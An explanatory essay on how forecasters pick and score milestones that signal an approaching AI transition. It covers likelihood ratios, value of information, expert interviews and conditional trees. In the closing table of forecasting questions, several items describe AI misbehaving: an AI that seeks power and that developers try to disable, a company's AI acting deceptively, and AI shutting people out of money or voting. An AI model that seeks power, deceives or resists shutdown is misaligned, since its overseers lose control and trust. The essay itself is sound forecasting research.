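# Milestones as signs of an approaching technological transition: how to choose them and judge them in advance

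## What a milestone is meant to show

Forecasters who expect a large technological change often name smaller events, called milestones, that should happen first. A milestone gives the forecaster, and anyone who doubts the forecast, something to check before the change arrives. Most recent examples concern artificial intelligence, but people also use milestones in forecasts about the climate, new foods and many other subjects.

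In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had its "automated research intern".

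An outsider might conclude only that OpenAI predicts its own work well, or might conclude that a fully automated researcher is about eighteen months off, or that AI research has already sped up. A suspicious reader might conclude only that the company chose its own milestone and then judged whether it had met it. These conclusions need different evidence, and much of the trouble with milestones starts when people treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

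### Terms

The *transition* is the large change that a forecast is about, such as AI doing most research or the economy growing several times faster. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use "transformative AI" for advances that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) splits the idea into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI could do so across most important aspects of life, and radically transformative AI could bring enough change to alter the metrics people use for human progress. The level matters because an event that is good evidence of upheaval in one domain, such as software, may not be good evidence of a broader transition.

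Many forecasts name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the transition. Loosely, AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but it has no agreed definition. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI would aim at an automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, finds the debate over whether we already have AGI unproductive. The threshold she proposes instead is a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans.

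A *milestone* is a specific event, named in advance, that is expected to come before the transition. An *indicator* is broader and includes any event or measured trend that people use to update the probability or date of the transition. For example, the split of an AI company's research budget between staff and computing power is an indicator. It becomes a milestone only once someone sets a level and commits to what reaching it would mean. The *predicted effect* is what the forecaster said would follow the milestone.

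*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether a milestone has been reached, including the deadline and whose word counts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", interpretability being the study of how AI models work inside. Without such criteria, two honest people could look at the same research in 2030 and disagree about whether the progress was major. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems are scored, avoids most of that disagreement, which is one reason so many AI milestones are benchmark scores.

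### Did it happen, does it matter, did anything follow?

A report that someone has reached a milestone raises three separate questions: did the event happen, is it evidence that the transition is near, and did the predicted effect follow? The answer to any one of these can be yes when the answers to the other two are no.

It is often hard to tell whether the event happened. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, so an arbiter had to decide and tighten the wording. In OpenAI's case, the company both defined "intern" and supplied the measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that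 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Even when everyone agrees that an event took place, it is evidence of a near transition only if it was more likely to happen with the transition close than with the transition far off or never coming. An event that was equally likely in both cases can't help anyone choose between the two views, however impressive it is.

A workshop in July 2025 shows how easily this can happen. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants, who included AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how the automation of AI research would go. The report sets out four:

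- AI takes over a growing share of the work and each gain speeds up the next, so that a 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold.
- AI takes over a growing share of the work, but the resulting discoveries are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, while others hold everything back.
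- AI automates some activities, and people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

The idea that some activities hold everything back rests on Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science about systems with several bottlenecks. Suppose coding and running experiments take up 60% of a research group's time, and AI makes them instantaneous. The other 40% still takes as long as before, so the group works two and a half times as fast, and no further improvement in coding will help.

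AI that writes most of the code fits all four pictures, and so does an AI intern that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. Yet many experts watch coding. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 22 transcripts discuss milestones that researchers expected or that would change their minds, and coding ability came up eight times. Coding is a reasonable milestone for judging how fast AI is improving, and someone who thought good AI coders were ten years away should revise their dates if such coders arrive early. It is much weaker evidence on whether progress will then run away or stall. A better milestone for that question would be AI choosing whole research programmes well, since on the Amdahl picture people still do this sort of work.

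A milestone can be reached without the predicted effect following. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval from realistic tasks across a wide range of jobs, with the help of hundreds of experts. *How close is AI to taking my job*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that if any benchmark could give early warning of AI automating jobs, it was this one. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI attributes this to the test, which it thinks leaves out much of what real jobs involve.

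Another possible reading is that the effect was on its way and hadn't arrived. Toner and colleagues describe how this could happen with automated research. If the resulting AI systems need a lot of fresh data, or a lot of trial and error, before they can do anything useful outside AI companies, large effects elsewhere will lag behind automation inside those companies. A forecast needs a deadline for the effect as well as a date for the milestone, because otherwise the forecaster can always blame a missing effect on this kind of lag.

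When OpenAI shared the news about its intern, it cautioned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't match its figures on agent use and coding, because the work hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' time.

### Four kinds of milestone

How much a milestone can support any of these judgements depends on how it connects to the transition.

Some milestones are *necessary steps*. Toner and colleagues list the ability to pick up new facts and skills on the fly as a likely prerequisite for highly automated AI research. People learn continuously, whereas the AI systems they describe could use only what was in their training data or what someone supplied for the task at hand. If a step like this really is necessary, its absence is strong evidence that the transition is not here yet. Its arrival is weaker evidence, because an unknown number of other obstacles may remain.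 To find prerequisites whose arrival is more informative, Cremer and Whittlestone propose mapping which capabilities depend on which, then watching the few that underpin many others. They call these canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They suggest that multi-layered learning methods were arguably a past example in AI, since they made possible unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition all at once. However, a step that seems necessary may turn out not to be, because engineers sometimes find a way around it.

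Other milestones are *correlated signs*, which tend to accompany the thing of interest without being part of it. For example, a person who passes the bar exam can usually go on to practise law, because studying for the exam also builds other abilities that a lawyer needs. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, also passed. But the software engineer Steve Newman points out in *Toward Better AI Milestones* that it did so by drawing on a huge amount of memorised material, and that it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and grasp of facts that legal practice requires. The correlation seen in people therefore did not extend to the machine. Newman thinks chess misled an earlier generation in the same way, because it seemed to demand general reasoning but turned out to need only a mechanical search with some rules of thumb.

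One way to avoid this problem is to watch for an *early instance of the effect itself*, such as AI displacing people in one particular job. This measures what matters directly, without relying on an exam. But Newman expects displacement to be a late sign in many jobs, since regulation and ordinary friction slow companies down even when the AI is good enough, though an overeager company will occasionally adopt AI before it is ready. First instances can also be flukes. A program called Racter "wrote" a book published in 1984, but it was little more than a stunt.

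Real work also changes as AI improves, and this can spoil the measurement. Newman's example is the public list of requested fixes that many open-source software projects keep. The share of open requests that AI can handle is a poor measure of progress, because once AI can handle a given type of request, someone will use it to clear them all. The requests still on the list will be the ones AI can't do, so the share will stay near zero however good AI gets.

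Finally, a milestone can be *a level on a measured trend*. The best-known such trend in AI is the time horizon, tracked by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, uses this trend to estimate when AI will become a superhuman coder. It estimates what time horizon and reliability a superhuman coder would need, and when the trend will get there. A trend gives forecasters new information every few months, even when nothing dramatic happens. But METR can measure only the trend. The level that counts as a superhuman coder is a judgement, so a forecaster can predict the trend correctly and still choose the wrong level. The choice of trend matters as well. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) complains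 that the trends behind AI forecasts rely heavily on what is easy to measure, when people care about how close AI is to doing AI research.

An event can belong to more than one of these kinds. OpenAI's intern, for example, is plausibly a necessary step towards its automated researcher, and it is also an early, closely supervised instance of AI doing research.

Signs that come earlier tend to establish less. Benchmarks come early, because an AI system has an ability before anyone puts it to use, but test conditions differ from real ones. Evidence from inside AI companies comes later but reflects real use. Toner and colleagues add that the most telling evidence, on whether AI can set research directions and lead whole projects, may be scarce until shortly before full automation.

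### Why forecasters bother

Despite these difficulties, one reason to use milestones rather than simply forecast the transition and wait is that the wait may be very long. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether more than two billion people will die or lose their homes because of climate change by 2100. No one can score a forecast on that question in time for the score to be useful. The average global temperature in 2040 won't settle the question, but it would remove some of the uncertainty sixty years sooner.

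Waiting may also leave no time to act. Cremer and Whittlestone describe a familiar problem in technology policy, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee before people deploy it and that afterwards it may be too late to shape them. The participants in the 2025 workshop thought a particularly bad version was possible, in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside a few companies and outsiders see little until the results are suddenly in use.

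The last reason to set milestones is to keep forecasters honest, or at least disciplined. A forecast that predicts nothing before its final date is compatible with anything that happens until then. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau both held assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. For example, AI models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected a plateau could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix. Newman describes the same habit over decades, in which someone proposes a test of machine intelligence, a program passes it, and people then decide that the test never required intelligence. Explaining away evidence is harder if both sides write down beforehand what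 they expect and how they would interpret a surprise. It is still possible, though, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data on automation will be enough to bring the two sides together.

Several kinds of evidence help show how well milestones do this job. Probability theory sets limits on how far any event can move a forecast, and it supplies a measure, the value of information, of how much a forecaster can expect to learn from a question. Structured interviews with experts show which events they would accept as reasons to change their minds. The historical record includes milestones that were reached without the predicted effect, and it now also includes many dated forecasts and one or two detailed scenarios that researchers can compare with events. Controlled trials test whether high benchmark scores carry over to real work. Disputed rulings show how much can depend on a definition,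 and researchers can look for the effect itself directly in economic statistics. Studies of how people respond to warnings also matter, because even a perfectly chosen milestone is of little use if nobody acts when it is reached.

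## Probability theory: how much a milestone can tell

Let U stand for the transition arriving by some date, and c for someone reaching a particular milestone before then. A forecaster starts with a probability for U, sees whether c happens, and ends with a new probability. Bayes' rule gives the new one:

P(U | c) = P(c | U) × P(U) / P(c)

The upright bar means "given", so P(c | U) is the probability of the milestone if the transition is coming. The rule works just as well for the transition not coming:

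P(not U | c) = P(c | not U) × P(not U) / P(c)

Divide one line by the other, and P(c) cancels:

P(U | c) / P(not U | c) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(c | U) / P(c | not U)]

Reaching a milestone multiplies the odds of the transition by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the milestone is if the transition is coming than if it is not. Suppose a forecaster gives the transition a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If a milestone is four times as likely when the transition is coming as when it is not, reaching it raises the odds to 4 to 4, a 50% chance.

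A milestone with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the forecast, however impressive it is. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a high probability, because the new odds also depend on the old ones (Crupi 2009). Someone who starts at 1% and sees a milestone with a ratio of 4 ends up at about 4%. Two people who agree on what a milestone means can therefore still disagree, after it is reached, about how likely the transition is.

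### Signs that fit every hypothesis

Intelligence analysts call this property of evidence *diagnosticity*. Richards Heuer explained it to CIA analysts in articles that became a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The book's chapter on weighing rival explanations, "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses", uses the example of a patient's high temperature. A doctor can infer from a fever that the patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever.

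Heuer's remedy is a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each hypothesis, instead of following the usual habit of picking a favourite hypothesis and collecting support for it. In the chapter's example, which uses invented evidence, the analyst judges whether Iraq will retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets no weight, because he might say one thing and do the other. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents get weight, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

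Some popular signs of an AI transition look rather like Saddam's statement. A company raising money has reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming. Others are more like the fever. If AI writes most of an AI company's code, that shows AI has improved, but not which of the four pictures of automated research is right. A likelihood ratio always compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses, so a forecaster has to name them before calling a milestone strong or weak evidence.

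### The value of information

The likelihood ratio applies after the milestone has happened. A forecaster choosing what to watch also needs to know how likely it is to happen at all, and what its absence would mean. The *value of information* (VOI) covers both:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) || P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) || P(U))

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new belief has moved from an old one. If the old probability is p and the new one is r, it is

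KL(r || p) = r × log₂(r / p) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r) / (1 − p))

KL can be read as a penalty for using an out-of-date probability. If the right probability is r and a forecaster keeps using p, KL is the extra surprise the forecaster should expect on learning the outcome. It is zero when p and r are equal and grows quickly when they are far apart. It is measured in bits, and one bit is what someone learns from seeing a fair coin land. The VOI formula averages the KL over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability.

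Learning the answer to U would remove all of a forecaster's uncertainty about it. That uncertainty, measured in bits, is the *entropy* of U, and it is the most that any question could reveal about U on average. Dividing VOI by the entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that a question should remove, on average. McCaslin and colleagues use this percentage as the main measure in their study of expert interviews, and they explain why the division is needed. Someone who gives U a one-in-a-million chance must also believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises that probability to 0.1%. For this forecaster, every question scores close to zero in bits, and only the percentage shows which questions matter more.

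A forecaster who moves from 20% to 50% has learned a lot but become less certain. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) shows that KL divergence, which measures how much the forecast changes, and the fall in entropy, which measures how much uncertainty drops, have the same expected value over the two possible answers, though they can differ for a single answer.

### Three milestones compared

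In this example, a forecaster gives the transition a 20% chance and considers three milestones with the same deadline. The probabilities are invented but typical of what people propose. Milestone A is a moderately hard one, such as an AI company letting AI systems choose most of its research projects. Milestone B is a dramatic one, such as a leading company dismissing all its researchers and progressing faster than before. Milestone C is an easy one, such as a new model beating the record on a well-known coding benchmark.

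| | A (moderate) | B (dramatic) | C (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 25% | 2% | 90% |
| Chance of the transition if it happens | 50% | 90% | 21% |
| Chance of the transition if it doesn't | 10% | 18.6% | 11% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 4 | 36 | 1.06 |
| Value of information, in bits | 0.120 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| Share of the maximum | 17% | 5% | under 1% |

For the moderate milestone the sum goes as follows. If it happens, the forecast moves from 20% to 50%, a KL of 0.322 bits. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 10%, a KL of 0.053 bits. Weighted by their chances, these come to 0.25 × 0.322 + 0.75 × 0.053, or 0.120 bits. The entropy of a 20% belief is 0.722 bits, so the milestone should remove about 17% of the uncertainty. (Readers who try the code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an Effective Altruism Forum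 post, will get 0.036, because it uses base-10 logarithms although its comments promise bits. The percentage comes out the same.)

The dramatic milestone would provide 1.65 bits of information if it happened, five times as much as the moderate one. But there is a 98% chance that it won't happen, in which case the forecast would fall only from 20% to 18.6%. Even if the milestone made the transition certain, its expected information would be under 7% of the maximum. People still seem drawn to such events. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that the experts they interviewed tended to propose dramatic, unlikely milestones over likelier, duller ones.

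Reaching the easy milestone, by contrast, can barely raise the probability of the transition. The chance that both happen can't exceed the chance of the transition, so P(U | c) can't exceed P(U) / P(c). Here that limit is 20% / 90%, or about 22%, however important the milestone is. Most of the milestone's small value as evidence comes from the 10% chance that it doesn't happen. Even if it were strictly necessary, so that missing it ruled out the transition, learning the outcome would remove only about 5% of the uncertainty on average, because the forecaster already expects the milestone to happen.

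Forecasters can therefore improve a poor milestone by changing its threshold or deadline. A new benchmark record may be nearly certain within two years but uncertain within six months. The question writers for McCaslin and colleagues adjusted thresholds when a yes or a no looked too likely.

VOI is one of several measures, which can rank the same milestones differently. *Finding useful questions*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Jonathan Nelson, compares it with diagnosticity, the expected size of the change in belief, and "probability gain", the improvement in how often one's best guess is right. The dramatic milestone ranks far higher by likelihood ratio alone, since that measure leaves out how unlikely the milestone is. It also ranks higher on probability gain. With no information, the best guess is that the transition won't come, which is right 80% of the time. Knowing whether the moderate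 milestone happened leaves that at 80%, because the transition is only 50% likely even when it does. Knowing whether the dramatic one happened raises it slightly, to 81.6%. So VOI suits a forecaster who wants the most accurate probability. Someone with a single drastic decision to make, who would act only if the probability reached 80% or 90%, may reasonably watch the dramatic milestone too.

Real questions often score well below the moderate one here. Dai and colleagues had eight AI models write intermediate questions for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They then measured how far the price moved around the time each intermediate question was answered. For the best model, the average move was worth 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for a move at a random moment and 0.129 bits for the biggest move in each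 period, chosen with hindsight. The periods lasted only a month and other news also moved prices, so these figures don't carry over directly to milestones years away. They do suggest that plausible, clearly worded questions are often uninformative.

### When the milestone doesn't happen

The 10% in the moderate milestone's column follows from the other numbers. Before anyone knows whether the milestone will be reached, the average of the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the present forecast: 25% × 50% + 75% × 10% = 20%. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already have reason to raise the forecast today. So if reaching a milestone would raise the forecast, not reaching it must lower the forecast.

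People often break this rule when they estimate the numbers separately. McCaslin and colleagues checked their survey for answers in which P(c) × P(U | c) exceeded P(U), and asked people to revise them. The forum post instead describes a mismatch as a sign that the forecaster has learned something by thinking about the milestone. In its example, a person starts at 10%, then works through one related event and reaches a total of 13%. Markets seem to do better than individuals. Across 2,088 cases, Dai and colleagues found that Polymarket's average price after an answer matched its average price before.

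A forecast can also fall gradually, before the milestone's deadline. Suppose the moderate milestone is equally likely to come in either half of its period and would be equally strong evidence in both. If it hasn't come by the halfway point, the forecast should already have fallen from 20% to about 16%. Keeping it at 20% until the deadline and then dropping it to 10% would ignore the evidence from the months without the milestone.

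But seeing no sign of an event is strong evidence against it only if we would probably have seen a sign had it been coming. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after American intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. The *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* chapter argues that the analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see preparations that India was trying to hide. Suppose they had a 90% chance of spotting preparations if a test was coming, and no chance of a false alarm. Seeing nothing would then cut the odds of a test by 90%. If they had only a 10% chance of spotting preparations, seeing nothing would cut the odds by only 10%. Similarly, when outsiders learn about a milestone inside an AI company only if the company chooses to tell them, hearing nothing is weak evidence that it hasn't been reached, unless the company would probably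 have told them.

### Several milestones at once

Forecasters who watch several milestones can multiply the likelihood ratios together only if the milestones are independent once we know whether the transition is coming. In that case, two milestones with a ratio of 4 each would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the milestones are two coding benchmarks that test nearly the same skill, a model that passes one will almost certainly pass the other, and the forecast should stay close to the 50% reached after the first.

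The general rule is to multiply the odds by the ratio for the new milestone *given* the ones that have already happened. Suppose one benchmark has been passed, and the other now has a 90% chance of being passed if the transition is coming and a 75% chance if it isn't. The second benchmark's ratio has then shrunk from 4 to 1.2, and passing it raises the forecast only to about 55%. People can also disagree about whether two milestones overlap. The forum post describes one person who sees two questions as almost the same and another who thinks both are critical.

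Asking forecasters about combinations of answers shows which questions tend to go together and how much each adds to the others. McCaslin and colleagues took four of their best questions and had forecasters give a probability for each of the sixteen patterns of yes and no, along with the probability of the ultimate outcome given that pattern. This method is laborious, and the work doubles with every question added.

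A forecaster can also combine milestones into one, with AND or OR. What this does is easiest to see through two terms from medical testing. *Sensitivity* is the chance of the milestone happening if the transition is coming. *Specificity* is the chance of it not happening if the transition isn't. Here is the moderate milestone again, joined with an independent one just like it:

| | One alone | Both (AND) | At least one (OR) |
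|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63% | 39% | 86% |
| Specificity | 84% | 98% | 71% |
| Chance of the transition if yes | 50% | 80% | 43% |
| Chance of the transition if no | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Share of the maximum VOI | 17% | 19% | 22% |

Joining milestones with AND makes a yes more convincing and a no less convincing, while OR does the reverse. McCaslin and colleagues suggest AND for weak signs that occur too easily, and OR for a strong sign that would miss many of the ways events could unfold. Their experts leaned towards AND, which was used in eight of ten questions about AI alignment (whether AI systems do what people intend) that joined different themes. For the two milestones here, OR does slightly better because they are already uncommon and requiring both makes a yes rarer still. AND would compare better if the milestones were easier to reach.

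Combining the two milestones into one loses information in either case. A forecaster who tracks them separately can tell one success from two and should remove about 30% of the uncertainty.

### Lead time

The formula has no term for time, so a milestone that comes ten years before the transition gets the same score as one that comes the day before, if the probabilities are the same. The transition itself gets the maximum score, even though it gives no warning. The forum post therefore excludes milestones whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome. This removes the worst cases but still leaves an incentive to choose events that come very late.

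A difference of a few days can greatly affect how informative a milestone is. One of the market questions that Dai and colleagues used was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed watching for the police to identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1's proposal was nearly identical, but required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The market moved by 0.135 bits when French police arrested two people on 25 October, but by only 0.002 bits when charges followed four days later, because traders had already taken in most of the news.

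A charge added little information once the arrests were public, although the stricter wording may look more rigorous because a charge is firmer evidence than an arrest. Similarly, an AI milestone that requires a published paper, an independent audit and a year of sales figures might only confirm what everybody has already worked out.

A simple solution is to fix the deadline first and compare only milestones that share it. McCaslin and colleagues first asked people for events by 2030, 2050 and 2070, and let them choose earlier years if they expected AI to move faster. Probability theory can't settle how early the deadline should be, because that depends on how long people take to respond.

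### Writing the numbers down first

This arithmetic depends on numbers that a forecaster could quietly change later. Suppose the moderate milestone happens and a sceptic says it was always going to. The sceptic has in effect raised its probability from 25% to about 90%, making it the easy milestone, which hardly changes anyone's estimate of the transition. If the milestone doesn't happen, someone who believes in the transition can likewise discount the result by deciding that the milestone was never very important. Both may be sincere, because people misremember their own forecasts.

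In a twenty-year study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how much political experts changed their views after learning whether their forecasts had come true. According to LeCompte's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on the study, experts whose forecasts failed changed their views less than Bayes' rule required. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and criticised their own, moved 59% of the required amount, while "hedgehogs", who had one big theory, moved 19%. Collins notes in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that hedgehogs moved the wrong way in some exercises. When their forecasts came true, foxes moved 60% of the required amount and hedgehogs 80%. The experts' excuses for failed forecasts included bad luck, a near miss, and being right about everything except the timing.

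Updating more on welcome evidence than on unwelcome evidence does more harm than updating too little. At these rates, a hedgehog who is attached to the idea that the transition is coming would go from 20% to 44% if the moderate milestone happened and to about 18% if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, that averages nearly 25%, so the hedgehog can expect to grow more confident just by watching milestones. A fox with the same attachment would go to 38% or 14%, which still averages 20%, so the fox updates too little but doesn't grow more confident on average.

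Writing down P(c), P(U | c) and P(U | not c) beforehand makes this visible. The three numbers must be consistent with P(U), so a reader can check the arithmetic and catch a forecaster who promises a big rise on success and no fall on failure. Afterwards, anyone can compare the predicted change in P(U) with the actual one. Heuer's procedure ends with a similar step, in which analysts say in advance what would change their minds, so that it is harder to explain away if it happens.

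A forecaster sometimes has good reason not to make the promised update. The milestone may have been reached in a way nobody had in mind, as when computers mastered chess by mechanical search, without the general reasoning the game had seemed to require. How it was reached is further evidence, with its own likelihood ratio, and can cancel most of the update. The written numbers are still useful because they show how large an exception the forecaster is making and how good the reason for it needs to be.

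## Structured expert interviews: how milestones are chosen

Bayes' rule can rank milestones, but someone has to propose them first. Experts are the natural people to ask, but asking them outright what must happen before human-level AI doesn't work very well, because machine-learning researchers know the methods they use every day and few have studied the whole route to it. Cremer and Whittlestone also point out that surveys asking for dates don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

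Two research groups have designed interviews to get round this. Cremer and Whittlestone asked experts what abilities AI was missing, then tried to work out which of these the others depended on. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what would change their minds, then measured how much each answer would change them.

### Mapping which abilities depend on which

Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps:

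1. Interview experts from several fields about what they know best. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation, turned around, becomes a milestone.
2. Bring experts together to draw a graph of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can draw separate graphs first and then merge them, voting where they can't agree.
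3. Pick the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck, meaning a milestone that is the only way through to something important. These are the canaries.

They illustrate this with election manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns, and might learn that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the capabilities a more convincing bot would need. If many arrows on that map started from sentiment analysis (identifying a writer's attitude from the text), regulators could watch that area of research instead of the whole field.

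The trial run was about human-level AI, which Cremer and Whittlestone define by the performance of an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economic tasks. It used interviews with 25 experts, 14 of whom worked in machine learning or other AI-related computer science. The rest came from fields such as psychology, animal cognition, philosophy and neuroscience. The interviewers asked, among other things, what deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would never be able to do. An earlier account of the trial, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), lists 34 milestones drawn from the answers. They range from grammar and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) to conscious perception.

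The experts never drew the graph, though. Cremer and Whittlestone drew it themselves, and they call it far from definitive. It gave them three candidate canaries:

- *Variable-binding representations*: breaking what comes in into separate abstract parts that the system can label and recombine. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can keep track of which animal is doing the chasing, and can swap in a fox. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all rested on this.
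- *Flexible memory*: storing knowledge, recognising when it applies and reusing it. They expected this to unlock continual learning, among other things.
- *Positing unobservables*: using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions.

The 2020 paper used the same 25 interviews but identified only the first two canaries. The authors found the third when they revised their map. The method picks canaries by counting arrows, and two people guessed each arrow here, so different guesses could easily change the choice. The 2020 paper also cites an earlier survey in which experts found many relationships between AI milestones plausible.

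### Ruling on the canaries today

Suppose a judge had to decide now, almost six years later, whether each canary has arrived.

The behaviour of today's leading models can't show whether they have achieved variable binding, because the definition calls for "abstract, discrete and disentangled" representations, which are internal to the network. The models write grammatical prose and prove difficult new theorems, so they have at least two of the abilities that were supposed to depend on variable binding, but perhaps neither grammar nor mathematics needed it. Someone would have to look inside the network and decide how discrete its representations must be to count.

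Two judges who agree on every fact about current systems could still disagree about whether the flexible memory milestone has been met, depending on how literally they read its definition. Many AI agents write notes to files, search them later and correct them, which is certainly storing and reusing knowledge. However, the interviewees were describing the limits of deep learning, so they may well have meant a network that itself changes as it learns, and a typical model's network stays fixed once training ends. In their 2026 report on automated AI research, Toner and colleagues still counted learning on the fly among the missing prerequisites.

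The case for positing unobservables is the strongest. Given a photograph of a street, an ordinary chatbot will estimate how many people are in it and guess what they are trying to do. It will sometimes be wrong, and the definition doesn't say how often it must be right, so judges could date the milestone anywhere from years ago to years from now.

All three are faculties, or theories about what intelligence is made of, which makes their arrival hard to date. Observable tests are easy to check, but as with chess and the bar exam, a program may pass one without having the ability it was supposed to detect. A sensible compromise is to choose faculties to watch for and write several tests for each in advance. For flexible memory, one test might be whether a model that has spent a month in an unfamiliar job, with no retraining by its developer, clearly outperforms a fresh copy of itself. Cremer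 and Whittlestone propose choosing the canaries first and developing benchmarks for them afterwards. Writing the benchmarks is probably the harder job, and a faculty that nobody can write a test for may not be worth listing.

The map is also hard to check, because its arrows have no dates and mean only that progress on one milestone makes progress on another more likely. Almost any order of events is compatible with that. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some canaries might come so shortly before the advances they make possible that nobody has time to prepare. They prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary.

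### Conditional trees

At the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin and colleagues started from a person's forecast rather than from the abilities AI lacks. Their final question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, by 2100. Extinction is more extreme than most transitions people forecast, but the procedure would work for any of them.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy) for about an hour each. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that could happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability the most. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. The interviewer and interviewee then repeated the exercise for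 2050 and 2070, each time assuming that the earlier events had occurred. This produced a *conditional tree*, a branching diagram of events with a forecast at the end of each branch. To encourage good answers, the researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

After the interviews, a team of eight wrote the resolution criteria, so interviewees didn't have to. The team looked for ways a question could resolve yes without the intended event, or no despite it. For example, one expert worried about AI locking large numbers of people out of control of their own lives in some administrative domain. The team turned this into five alternatives, any of which would count. One was AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year, and another was AI systems keeping 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national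 election.

This team also had trouble with milestones based on an AI's faculties. Another expert had proposed as a milestone the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a phrase from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The team's question resolves yes if, by 2030, Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This rule gives a clear result, but forecasters have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as AI progress.

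The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute rating each question, then around twenty minutes on each of a much smaller set. They ended up rating thirteen questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also rated a few of these questions each. A question's score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove, on average.

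| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
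| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading company's AI is found to have acted deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI wins a well-known Turing test bet (popular question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches graduate students in an open-ended exam (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
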